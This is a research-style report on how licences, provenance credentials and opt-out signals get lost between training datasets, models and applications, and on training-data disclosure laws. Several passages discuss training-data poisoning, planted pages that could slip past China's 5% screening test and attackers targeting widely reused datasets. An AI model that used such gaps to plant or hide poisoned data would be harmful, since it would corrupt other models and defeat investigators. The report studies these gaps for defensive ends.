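Even when a dataset or model had both the licence text and a notice, the notice was seldom passed on. Dataset notices reappeared in 16 of 58 linked models (27.59%), and model notices reappeared in 121 of 2,104 links to applications (5.75%). The dataset figure rests on few cases, but the difference between the platforms is too large to be due to chance. Jewitt and colleagues suggest that it arises from how each platform stores licences. GitHub users keep the licence in a file beside the code, so it gets copied with the code. Hugging Face users pick a licence tag for the item's web page, which is easily left behind when people copy the data.

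The audit warns that reusing a work without the licence text may fall outside the licence and infringe copyright. This risk seems small when the owner chose the MIT tag, since the owner could hardly object to people relying on it. The risk is much greater when whoever chose the tag had no right to license the work.

Books3 was such a case. Its compiler packaged 196,640 books from a pirate library, and the dataset circulated under an MIT label. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists Anthropic's Claude and Meta's LLaMA among the models trained on it. Anthropic later paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The court had held that training on the books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not, so Anthropic's liability depended on where its copies came from.

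In the third audit, "licence laundering" means giving a licence to something that had none, or replacing one type of licence with another. Of 232,270 chains from dataset to application, 62.3% included at least one item with no declared licence. In the remaining chains, when the dataset had a permissive licence, the application also had one 95.1% of the time. For every type of licence with stronger obligations, the application's licence matched the dataset's less than 7% of the time. Share-alike licences, which require derivatives to carry the same terms, carried through to the application in 739 of 15,678 cases.

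The 95.1% figure is weak evidence that anyone passed a licence on. In the drift audit, 91.9% of the links from permissively licensed models led to permissively licensed applications, but permissive licences made up 91.1% of all application licences in those chains. Developers could produce nearly the same result by choosing MIT out of habit, without checking the model's licence.

These three audits share a team, a method and much of their data, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. But the Data Provenance Initiative and LG used other methods and also found that licence labels tend to become more permissive than their sources' terms.

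### One chain, three losses

The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 turns sentences into lists of numbers so that a program can compare their meanings. At least 1,656 applications on GitHub use it. The two 2026 audits between them show what goes missing on the way to those applications:

1. *From sources to datasets.* The model's page names 21 training datasets. Nine have no declared licence, so a developer can't tell from their labels what terms apply to the text inside.
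2. *From datasets to model.* Three of the other datasets have share-alike terms. The model's publisher tagged it Apache-2.0, a permissive licence without that requirement.
3. *From model to application.* Apache-2.0 requires anyone who passes on the work to include the licence text. The model's repository doesn't contain the text, so application developers have no copy from the publisher to include.

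A developer at the end of this chain sees a single reassuring label, and everyone who contributed to it may have been honest. The publisher may even have been entitled to choose Apache-2.0, because it is unsettled whether a model trained on share-alike text counts as a derivative of that text. But the developer can't tell from the label that this legal question exists.

### Most chains cannot be followed

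MiniLM is unusual because its publisher listed the training data. Of the 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face in August 2025, only 136,890 (7.1%) had any training dataset listed in their metadata. An earlier study that Jewitt and colleagues cite put the share at about 14%.

The 7.1% includes many models that nobody uses. The team also looked at models with at least one "like", together with the models they were built from, and credited each model with any datasets declared for its ancestors. They could then link 39,942 of 152,246 models (26%) to a dataset. That is a fairer estimate for models people care about, but it is still generous, because a model counts as linked even if its publisher named only one of many datasets used.

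A search for every model trained on a poisoned dataset will find only those whose publishers declared that they used it. Searches for models trained on dangerous laboratory protocols or on a badly skewed dataset would be incomplete for the same reason. It is easier to trace which model another was built from, since publishers name the base model for 29.6% of models.

The losses are concentrated in a small share of datasets. Jewitt and colleagues found that a tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model gained a licence that its dataset lacked. ImageNet-1K, a collection of labelled pictures, is used by 243 models, which are in turn used by 1,709 applications. Good records for a small number of datasets would therefore repair a large share of the chains. An attacker could also do the most damage through those datasets.

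### Would a safety warning survive?

The closest evidence comes from StarCoder, a model that writes code. Its machine-learning licence is the type that prohibits uses such as surveillance or medical decision-making, and such a prohibition is much like a safety warning with legal force. Of the 321 applications that use StarCoder and have a known licence, 314 dropped that type of licence.

An ordinary warning has less support than a licence, since it has no standard codes and no lawyers checking it. Copyleft licences, the strictest share-alike type for software, lasted from model to application in 39.0% of cases, compared with 4.2% for machine-learning licences. Jewitt and colleagues point to the decades of software tools that support copyleft. These tools may have helped, but some of the programmers would probably have chosen copyleft anyway, so the tools probably don't explain the whole difference.

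A warning about a dataset protects the person who reads it, whereas a licence mostly protects somebody else. A developer in a hurry may prefer not to know about a licence, but would want to know that a dataset contains planted text. Passing that warning on, however, means admitting to a possible flaw in the developer's own model. Warnings are therefore probably more likely than licences to survive the first hand-over, but no more likely to survive later ones. Researchers could test this with little effort by choosing datasets with known warnings and checking whether the documentation of models trained on them mentions those warnings.

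### Corpora built from openly licensed text

Another approach is to accept only sources whose terms are clear from the start. *The Common Pile v0.1* describes an eight-terabyte corpus built this way from 30 sources. Its selection rules allowed only public-domain text and text under licences that permit any use, including commercial use and modification.

The team took the most care in deciding which licence labels to trust. It left out OpenAlex, a large index of research papers, because its licence information was unreliable, and a collection of YouTube transcripts for similar reasons. It also avoided text written by language models, since nobody has settled who may license the output of a model trained on unlicensed work. For video, the team chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand and transcribed over 470,000 hours of speech. Some mislabelled text probably still got in. For example,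 a public-domain government report may quote a copyrighted book. Some owners may also have changed their terms since the team collected the data in late 2024.

The builders also compared their corpus with earlier ones:

| Corpus | Size | Effect of its licence policy |
|---|---|---|
| Common Pile | 7.6 TB | Leaves out large sources with doubtful labels |
| Common Corpus | 7.4 TB | Covers more languages, but lacks full licence details for some documents |
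| KL3M | 3 TB | Rejects share-alike text, so consists almost entirely of government documents |
| Open License Corpus | 0.85 TB | Includes Hacker News discussions, which have no open licence |

To test whether such a selective corpus was good enough, the team trained two seven-billion-parameter models, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. They performed about as well as models with similar training budgets, such as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 at the same size. This shows that a developer can track licences carefully and still get a small model that is competent by 2023 standards, but the method may not work for today's largest models. Even Ai2 pretrained Olmo 3 on about three times as many tokens as the larger run.

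The Common Pile's main safety benefit is that anyone may lawfully publish and inspect all of it. Copyright complaints forced hosts to take down the Pile, an earlier open corpus, which made it harder for outsiders to study. Researchers can search the Common Pile for planted text or dangerous instructions without the risk of such a takedown, and can share what they find.

Open licensing does little to keep planted text out, however. The corpus includes wikis, GitHub comments and question-and-answer forums, where almost anyone can post and the site's rules automatically put contributions, including planted text, under an open licence.

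## Can content credentials and opt-out signals follow a work into a corpus?

Licence labels often get lost because people keep them apart from the data, on a web page or in a separate file. A photograph, recording or video can hold its provenance record inside the file. The main specification for these records, called Content Credentials, comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A creator who objects to AI training can also put the refusal in the file, or post it on the website where the work appears.

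### How a Content Credential works

The reporter who covered the river flood might also have photographed it, using a camera that makes Content Credentials. C2PA (2026) sets out what the camera does in version 2.3 of the specification, from January. (Version 2.4 was out by August.)

1. The camera writes several assertions, which are separate statements about the photograph, such as the camera model and the location.
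2. It hashes the image and stores the hash in another assertion. C2PA calls this a hard binding, because the hash matches that exact file and nothing else, not even a smaller copy.
3. It lists all the assertions in a claim, with a hash of each.
4. It signs the claim with a secret key. The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest, which the camera embeds in the image file.

In outline, with H as the hash function:

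```
b         = H(image bytes)
a         = H(assertion containing b)
claim     = [a, hashes of the other assertions]
signature = Sign(secret key, claim)
```

A program called a validator checks these links in reverse. If somebody changes one pixel, the image no longer matches the hash in the assertion. If they also update that hash, the assertion no longer matches the hash in the claim. If they then rewrite the claim, they need the camera's key to sign it.

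The validator must also identify the key's owner. As part of a conformance programme, C2PA maintains a trust list of the authorities that may issue certificates to signers, and a similar list for services that sign timestamps (C2PA, 2025). A trusted timestamp lets a validator accept the photograph even after the camera's certificate has expired.

Since version 2.0, the trust list has covered hardware and software rather than people. A valid signature on the river photograph therefore identifies the camera, not the reporter. The claim also separates assertions the signer vouches for from those it only gathered, such as a caption typed by the reporter. Nobody has vouched for the caption, which is a problem for AI training because many image models learn from pairs of pictures and captions.

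When the newspaper's picture editor crops the photograph, the editing program adds a second manifest that lists the edits, refers to the camera's version as an ingredient and holds a hash of the new file. Validators check the image against the newest manifest and treat the older one as part of the file's history. The editor may delete an assertion from the earlier manifest, such as the location of a source's home, but the new claim must record the deletion. Nobody may delete the list of edits or the hard binding.

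### Where the photograph loses its credential

A photograph may lose its Content Credential as soon as a newspaper publishes it. IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026), a monthly survey by a standards body for the news industry, analysed 7,350 images from 477 publishers in November. Only 9.9% had any IPTC metadata, the traditional fields for captions and credits, and 0.54%, or about 40 images, had a Content Credential. IPTC samples only the main photograph in each article, the one most likely to have kept its metadata, so the shares among all images on these sites are probably lower.

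IPTC's *About Metawatch* compares its results with a 2018 survey by the watermarking company IMATAG. The share of news images with no metadata rose from 80% to 89.3% by September 2026. IPTC can't tell whether software stripped an image's metadata or the image never had any, so neither figure is strictly a removal rate. Publishers can keep metadata if they want to, and some have clearly changed their systems. USA Today had credits on none of its images in 2019 and on 95% of its main photographs in September 2026, while the Washington Post's share fell from 31% to zero.

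Resizing is a harder problem. Many publishers use a content delivery network, a service that stores copies of a site's files and makes smaller versions for phones. A smaller version has different bytes, so it no longer matches the manifest's hard binding, even if the network copies the manifest. The network would have to sign a new manifest for every size to keep the chain intact. C2PA advises against frequent signing in its implementation guidance because making a manifest takes a fair amount of work.

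People sometimes have good reason to remove Content Credentials deliberately. Masnick (2026) describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in which a filmmaker wants to pass footage of corporate wrongdoing to journalists anonymously. Her editing software creates Content Credentials and asked for her name when she installed it, so she has reason to strip them from the file because they could identify her.

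If the credential reaches the public web, a crawler that saves the unaltered file will keep it. But image datasets often hold only web addresses and captions, so each user has to download the images. The user's software then usually shrinks them to a common size and saves them again, which breaks the binding. The training program then turns each file into a grid of pixel values, which doesn't include the credential.

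Although a credential thus can't reach the model, the dataset's documentation can include its contents. A builder could run a validator on each file before resizing it and save the signer, the time and the validation result in that image's row. C2PA also has a hash for collections of files and suggests using it for the folders of a training set.

### Finding a lost credential

C2PA provides two ways to reconnect a stripped image with its provenance record, called a manifest. A watermark is an invisible pattern in the pixels that can hold an identifier. A fingerprint is a short code computed from how the image looks, so near-copies get similar codes. For either to work, the owner must first deposit the manifest in an online repository. A dataset builder who finds a bare copy can then read the watermark or compute the fingerprint and use it to look up the manifest. Digimarc, which sells watermarks,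 points out that version 2.1 of the specification gave web browsers and other tools a standard way to do this.

The lookup fails if the owner never deposited the manifest, or if cropping or compression has damaged the watermark. It can also return the wrong record. C2PA's own definition concedes that a fingerprint isn't statistically unique, and in a large corpus even very rare errors add up. As an invented example, take a one-in-a-billion chance that two unrelated pictures match, and a repository of 100 million records. The chance that a picture with no record of its own gets at least one false match is

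```
1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁸) ≈ 9.5%
```

A builder who looked up a billion such pictures would attach about 95 million wrong credentials.

A correct match can also mislead, because lookup has to tolerate small changes in the pixels to recognise a resized copy. If an attacker subtly alters a signed photograph, the altered copy may still lead to the original's clean record. C2PA forbids using watermarks and fingerprints as hard bindings for this sort of reason, and a dataset builder should likewise record a recovered credential as weaker evidence than an intact one.

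### Where to put a refusal

C2PA once had its own assertion about AI training but removed it in version 2.0. The Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) now publishes a replacement, which can mark training as allowed, constrained or not allowed. IPTC's *CAWG Training and Data Mining Assertion* reports that one of 502 publishers, IPTC itself, uses it.

IPTC's unsigned Data Mining field serves a similar purpose. CEPIC, an association of picture agencies, values the field because a refusal recorded there stays with an image when an agency's customer publishes it. This works only if the customer's website keeps the metadata, and most news sites don't.

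The main alternative is robots.txt, a file on a website that lists which crawlers may visit which pages. Image software can't strip it, but it applies only to that site. If 20 newspapers publish an agency's photograph, each newspaper's robots.txt governs its own copy, regardless of the photographer's wishes. Site owners must also name crawlers individually, and IPTC observes that they often learn a crawler's name only after it has visited. The RSL Collective's *written evidence (AIC0023)* to the British parliament adds that a publisher who blocks a crawler to prevent training may also disappear from search results.

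A working group at the IETF, the internet's main standards body, is trying to separate those uses. The August draft by Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, has just two categories, so a site that welcomes search engines but refuses training would publish this:

```
train-ai=n, search=y
```

If two statements conflict, the refusal applies, as under the strictest-terms rule for merging licences. If a site states no preference, its preference is unknown, and the draft gives no guidance on what a developer should do. The draft covers only the training of models that generate content, so a company could use a refused page to train a classifier that detects dangerous text without going against the stated preference.

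Really Simple Licensing (RSL) is a file format that lets a site state licence terms, including payment, rather than just a yes or no. The site can link to its terms from robots.txt, its pages, its news feeds or its server's responses. IPTC's *RSL — License* lists two of 502 publishers, Bild and The Guardian, as users.

Registries store opt-outs separately from both the file and the website. TCAI, an advocacy group, reported in about 2024 that Stability AI and Hugging Face had agreed to honour a Do Not Train registry run by the start-up Spawning. Melcher System's *Securing the Visual Record* describes a newer design by Liccium, which links signed declarations to fingerprints of the works. This kind of registry can cover copies anywhere on the web, but it has the same lookup errors as any system that uses fingerprints.

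| Signal | Location | After someone copies the work | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAWG assertion | Signed record in the file | Lost if software strips metadata | Almost unused by news publishers |
| IPTC Data Mining field | Unsigned field in the file | Lost if software strips metadata | In IPTC's guidelines, rarely survives |
| robots.txt | Website | Stays behind | Standard since 2022, widely used |
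| IETF preferences | Website or server response | Stays behind | Draft without consensus in August |
| RSL | Website or server response | Stays behind | Published, few news users |
| Registry | Separate database | Applies if a lookup finds the work | Voluntary, with no common registry |

The IETF work has gone slowly. According to the group's notes from March, it had tried to finalise the drafts but failed to reach consensus, and the chairs proposed cutting the contentious terms. IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* gave August 2026 as the target for both of the group's documents. The vocabulary draft from that month still carried a warning that it didn't reflect consensus, and the companion draft on attaching preferences to web content had expired earlier in the year.

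Publishers face a confusing choice of opt-out signals. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* counts at least ten mechanisms, and IPTC's guidelines recommend thirteen techniques. Cloudflare, which runs a large content delivery network, has its own mechanism with separate settings for search, AI answers and training. IPTC's *robots.txt — Content-Signal* found it on 21 of 502 publishers' sites, making it more common than RSL but still rare. Under EU copyright law a refusal must be machine-readable, and IPTC describes how the European Commission will list generally agreed protocols. A short official list would also help developers, who can now overlook a refusal because their software doesn't read its format.

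### The growth of restrictions

*Consent in Crisis* (2024), the first large measurement of refusals, examined the websites behind C4 and other major corpora. It found that in less than a year, site owners had used robots.txt to restrict about 5% of the tokens. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a new consent protocol, recounts the same history, in which such restrictions hardly existed in April 2023 but covered more than a quarter of the tokens from the most actively maintained sites by April 2024.

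Terms of service restricted far more, nearly 45% of the tokens. These are legal documents written for people, and a crawler that reads only robots.txt would miss them. Machine-readable signals conveyed only a small part of the restrictions site owners had written. Some terms may have restricted only certain uses, so crawlers did not necessarily miss eight refusals for every one they detected. *Consent in Crisis* also warned that restrictions would make corpora older and less diverse, with less news and fewer forums.

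*Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that the share of reputable news sites blocking AI crawlers rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025. IPTC's latest figures show 49% of publishers blocking at least one of 63 AI crawlers, but its sample is different and more international, so the lower figure isn't evidence that blocking has declined. In IPTC's sample, Common Crawl's crawler is blocked most often, at 41.3%, ahead of OpenAI's GPTBot at 38.1%.

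Outside the news industry, the figures are lower and harder to interpret. *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025) found rules for GPTBot on almost 21% of the 1,000 most popular sites in July 2025, but not all of these rules were refusals. According to Cloudflare data cited in *terms.txt*, GPTBot is the AI crawler that sites most often block by name and also the one they most often explicitly allow.

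A new opt-out doesn't affect data already collected. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined CommonPool, an image dataset drawn from Common Crawl. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, yet 353,000 of the robots.txt files the researchers retrieved named its crawler. They suspect that the owners added these rules after Common Crawl had archived their pages. People who download the images today use software with a different name, so a rule against Common Crawl's crawler doesn't stop them.

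A dataset could record any opt-out in force at capture and the date the builder last checked for one. Without this information, a later user can't distinguish a site that never objected from one that objected a month after capture.

### Do crawlers obey?

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) tested whether bots comply with robots.txt files. The study first recorded how bots behaved under a permissive file, then made the rules progressively stricter. One version asked bots to wait 30 seconds between pages, another limited them to certain pages, and the last told most of them to stay off the site entirely. The bots obeyed some instructions and ignored others.

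Crawlers from well-known companies seem to respect robots.txt more than scrapers in general do. *Is Misinformation More Open?* cites one earlier study in which the major AI crawlers generally respected robots.txt, and another in which AI bots complied only moderately, partly because of spoofing. A crawler identifies itself by a name that anyone can copy, so if another scraper uses GPTBot's name and ignores robots.txt, OpenAI can appear responsible.

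The best-known accusation concerns the AI search company Perplexity. *terms.txt* recounts that in August 2025 Cloudflare documented Perplexity using undeclared crawler names and changing networks to fetch pages from sites that had blocked its declared crawler. This is evidence of evasion but not necessarily of training, because a search company also fetches pages to answer users' questions. *Consent in Crisis* had already suggested that companies accused of ignoring robots.txt might be distinguishing between these two purposes.

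Keller and Thomson warn in their draft that preferences are not a security mechanism. A laboratory could use them to ask reputable developers not to collect its test questions or hazardous protocols, but it should put anything truly dangerous behind a login. Opt-out signals don't help find planted data, because an attacker who wants a page in a corpus will allow every crawler.

### What a signature is worth to a safety team

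Under C2PA's principles, the specification must not include judgments about whether provenance data is good or bad. A validator confirms that the record belongs to the file and that nobody has tampered with it. An attacker can sign a harmful image with an ordinary phone, and a genuine photograph can show a staged scene or a page of bomb-making instructions.

Even the narrow statement that a camera took the picture can be false. In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, Buchanan (2026) published an AI-generated image that passed validation as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel Camera app. Google had advertised the app as having the highest security rating then available under C2PA's programme. Buchanan argues that anyone who gains full control of an Android phone can make it sign files its sensor never captured, and that hardware flaws in phones already sold can't realistically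 be patched.

In September, Apple announced its own version, which signs image data at capture, for the iPhone 18 Pro. Gregory (2026), who has campaigned for such features for more than a decade, welcomes it in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* but sees unanswered questions. Buchanan's demonstration concerns Android, so it does not show how well Apple's design would resist attack.

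Signatures are more useful after a compromise has been discovered. If investigators learn that attackers have compromised an app or key, they can find every image in the corpus that was signed with it, provided the corpus builder saved the signers' details. For now they would find few images, because credentials rarely survive on news sites.

Labels for AI-generated images are probably the most practical safety use, because they let builders leave out machine-made material when they want a corpus of human work. Content Credentials and IPTC metadata both have a field for this. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining IPTC metadata* that Google and Meta now read the IPTC fields to label AI images. The IPTC fields are unsigned, so a forger can delete the label, and a photographer who objects to training could add it falsely, hoping builders will skip the picture. Labels can also be wrong by accident.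 In the Czech article *Když fotíte realitu a sociální síť vidí AI*, Vít describes social networks marking ordinary photographs as made with AI.

A filter based on labels removes only the AI images that still have them. If a share s of the images in a crawl are AI-generated, and a share r of those still have their labels, then after filtering the AI-generated share is

```
s(1 − r) / (1 − sr)
```

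If 20% of images are AI-generated and 10% of those keep their labels, filtering out the labelled images reduces the AI-generated share only to about 18%. If 90% kept their labels, the share would fall to 2.4%. Corpus builders should therefore not treat an unlabelled image as human-made.

Detection by the companies that make the generators could raise r. CEPIC explains that signatories to the EU's new code of practice will offer free detection through an API, and that it should work even on stripped images. Fact-checkers currently have to upload each image by hand to each company's system. A dataset builder would need to check billions of images, so the benefit depends on how many queries the companies allow.

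Text is much harder to cover, and it makes up most of a language model's corpus. Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification added a way to embed a manifest in plain text as a string of invisible Unicode characters. A newspaper could sign the flood article this way, but after the usual stripping and cleaning, the text would no longer match the hash. A program that deletes unusual characters would also remove the manifest.

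Masnick says Anthropic has added watermarks to its models' text because of EU rules, and objects that a watermark shows only that somebody used AI. It doesn't distinguish an article that a model wrote from one that a non-native English speaker wrote and asked a model to polish. A corpus builder who filtered out watermarked text would discard both.

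## What must developers disclose about their training data?

Creators and researchers who can't use a work's labels to trace it into a training corpus have to rely on what the developer discloses. Until recently, developers could disclose nothing. The European Union and California now require developers to publish summaries of their training data, and China requires them to keep records that regulators can ask about.

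### The European Union's public summary

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires every company that puts a general-purpose AI model, open or closed, on the European market to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the model's training content. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and companies have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones.

The form comes from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) and covers every stage from pretraining to post-training. Providers describe the languages and types of content, and choose one of three ranges for the amount of data. For text, the ranges are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. Providers then describe their sources, some in much more detail than others:

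| Source | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one, general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether any such deal exists, and the type of media |
| Other private datasets | Names if already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| The provider's own crawling | Crawler names, purposes, behaviour and dates, types of website, top 10% of domains |
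| User data | Whether the provider used any, from which services, and the type of media |
| Output of other models | Names of the models if they are on the market, otherwise a description |

Providers needn't reveal how much of the corpus came from each source. The Commission asks for little information about licensed data because the rights holders already know about the deals they signed. That makes sense for rights holders, but safety researchers learn only that some deal exists.

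The thresholds also allow large omissions. A public dataset counts as large only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of its type that the provider used. At most 33 text datasets can qualify, and a provider that used 10 trillion tokens of public text could leave a dataset of 290 billion tokens unnamed.

The list of domains covers only pages that the provider crawled itself or had crawled on its behalf. Common Crawl's snapshots count as a public dataset, so a provider that gets all its web text from them can name Common Crawl and list no domains. A provider with its own crawler lists the top 10% of domains by amount of content (small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower). The list would probably include a newspaper's site but not a site that an attacker set up to plant a few pages. The Commission recommends, but doesn't require, that providers answer anyone with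 a legitimate interest who asks about unlisted domains.

Providers must also describe how they respected opt-outs and removed illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material. The form does not require them to address planted text or lawful but hazardous material such as laboratory protocols.

On 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, get access to models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The AI Office may check that a provider has filled in the form correctly, but it won't check whether particular works were in the training data.

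The approach of that date seems to have prompted more developers to publish summaries. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), a think tank commentary from December, found no proper summary for OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 or Mistral's 3-series. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before enforcement began. At about that time, Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* found summaries for eleven models from seven providers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

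Anthropic, Mistral and xAI had not yet used the form. Maynard attributes most of the gaps to the later deadline for older models, but that deadline doesn't apply to Mistral's 3-series, which came out four months after the duty took effect.

Maynard also found the summaries hard to compare. No official registry lists them, and providers publish them in formats ranging from PDF files to an interactive web page. SmolLM3, an open model with three billion parameters, falls in the same top size range for training text as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.5, so the size field doesn't distinguish a small model from some of the largest.

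### California's twelve topics

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems released to Californians since the start of 2022, whether free or paid. Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal (2026), in *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act*, note that it also covers companies that substantially modify or fine-tune somebody else's model. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets that addresses at least twelve topics:

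1. The sources or owners of the datasets
2. How the datasets serve the system's purpose
3. The number of data points, which may be a range
4. The types of data points
5. Whether the data includes material under copyright, trademark or patent
6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. Whether they include personal information
8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information
9. Any cleaning or other processing, and its purpose
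10. The period of collection
11. The dates of first use
12. Whether the developer used synthetic data

The list includes several fields a safety team would want, especially the sources, processing and collection period. But the statute requires only a summary, and developers have taken advantage of that.

AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) predicts that the state will enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law. AB 2013 exempts systems whose only purpose is security and integrity or the operation of aircraft, and defence systems available only to a federal body. A bill in Congress would create national requirements for the most powerful models.

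### China, Japan and the United Kingdom

China's rules are the only ones covered here that require source records for safety reasons. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) require providers to train on data from lawful sources. Providers must also explain the sources, size and types of their training data, and the rules they used to label it, if a regulator asks.

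*Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service* (2024), a technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, requires providers to have collection records for data they gathered themselves, a licence for open data, a contract for purchased data and proof of authorisation for users' data. Before collecting from a source, a provider must assess a sample and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. It must check again after collection. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

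Records for each source are much closer to what a poisoning investigator needs than a general summary is. The 5% test is less useful for investigating poisoning. If an attacker planted 200 pages on a site with 100,000, only 0.2% of the site would be poisoned, and the site would pass even if the sample represented it perfectly. These rules also use "safety" more broadly than most of the AI safety literature does. The harmful content they cover includes political speech that the state forbids, as well as discrimination and violence.

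Japan published a non-binding code on 25 August 2026. According to *AI's Black Box Has Entered the Chain of Title* (Brinsa, 2026), providers that follow it either publish an overview of their models, types of training data and collection methods or explain why they won't. A rights holder preparing legal action can give a provider a page's address and ask whether it trained on material from that page. A user who finds that an output closely resembles an existing work can ask a similar question. Brinsa points out that the companies with the cleanest records have the most reason to take part.

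The United Kingdom does not impose such a disclosure duty on developers. In its August 2026 response to Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, the government said it was considering transparency as part of a wider review of creators' control over their work and had not decided whether to legislate.

### Two disclosures put to use

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists "publicly available data, data that we partner with third parties to access", information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) lists "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets". The proprietary datasets include some that Inflection commissioned and some made of "synthetic distilled data".

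The reporter who wrote about the river flood would learn almost nothing from either one. Her article was free to read on the web, so it is one of billions of pages in a category that both companies used. She couldn't tell whether a model was trained on it.

An investigator might know that attackers controlled a certain website for three days in June. OpenAI's disclosure that it began collecting data around 2018 doesn't help the investigator work out whether it collected pages from that site on those days. Inflection's disclosure is more useful because the term "distilled" means that some of the data came from another model, whose faults the new model may have inherited. But the list of sources doesn't identify that other model, so the investigator can't examine it for faults.

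A researcher studying bias would want to know how much text came from each language, region or group, but these descriptions of sources don't give those shares. Orr's *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (2026) similarly finds that readers can't judge from OpenAI's disclosure whether the data might disadvantage certain populations. *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), the law firm Goodwin's comparison of OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures, finds that neither company identifies a specific dataset.

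In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn of this gap between a transparency policy's goals and the information it requires. They also describe gaps in enforcement and in outcomes, since even a complete and accurate disclosure has no effect unless somebody can act on it.

A properly completed EU form would do somewhat better. The reporter could search the list of domains for her newspaper, and the bias researcher would get a description of the languages in the data. The investigator would learn the names of the large public datasets and of any model on the market that generated training data.

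An investigator could struggle to work out which release of a model was the first trained on bad data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) applies its descriptions of data types and quantities to every later release in that model's lifecycle. If one release misbehaved and an earlier one didn't, those descriptions wouldn't show how the training data had changed between them.

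Of these rules, Japan's comes closest to what the investigator needs, because it allows questions about whether a single web address is in the training data. The investigator could ask about the address of a suspected planted page, and the answer would reveal very little of the company's collection. Japan could extend the right to ask to security researchers, but providers would have to check who was asking, because an attacker could use the same question to find out whether a planted page was in the training data.

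Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies out of 100 on what they make public, shows how much these laws have to change. The average score in its December 2025 edition was 40, down from 58 in the previous edition of May 2024, though the fall is partly due to added companies and changes to some questions. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Orr reports that training data was among the most opaque areas, particularly how companies acquired it and what its characteristics were. The new edition came out before California's law took effect and before the EU began enforcement, so it can't show whether either has worked.

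### Trade secrets, speech and lawsuits

The main argument for more detailed disclosure is accountability. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) summarises a July 2026 court brief in which AI researchers and two advocacy groups argue that nobody can properly assess a model without basic information about its training data. Undisclosed data can include personal information, illegal material or test questions that inflate a model's scores.

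xAI, the company behind the Grok models, sued to block AB 2013 days before it took effect. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company argues that its datasets are trade secrets and "valuable precisely because they are not public". It later added that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what to collect. California replies that the law asks only for high-level descriptions, and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

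Open Future doubts that developers have much to hide. It suspects that the major ones all pretrain on nearly everything publicly available, in which case their lists of top domains would look almost identical. This is a good reply to the trade-secret objection to naming websites, but a weaker one for licensed data, filters and the proportions in the final mix, where companies probably differ more and a rival could learn something. Researchers would also find those details useful, so the objection still has some force.

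xAI's other main argument is that the law compels it to speak, contrary to the First Amendment. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, set out the tests a court might apply. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that it tailored the law narrowly to a compelling interest, and few laws survive. Laws on commercial speech usually face an intermediate test, which asks whether the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. A more lenient test, named after the *Zauderer* case, allows a state to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures that aren't unduly burdensome.

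On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues. In the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he reasoned that the summaries are probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models. He applied intermediate scrutiny and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, though it had a "distinct possibility" of doing so later. He also rejected the complaint that "high-level summary" is too vague, because the statute follows the phrase with a precise list.

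The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. One judge, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by 28 November, and the duty to disclose remains in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so a ruling would not settle the constitutional claims.

The Institute for Law & AI warns that xAI's arguments in this case, if accepted, would also threaten California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks. If xAI wins, safety researchers could therefore lose access to those frameworks, which would be a much greater loss than the vague training data summaries.

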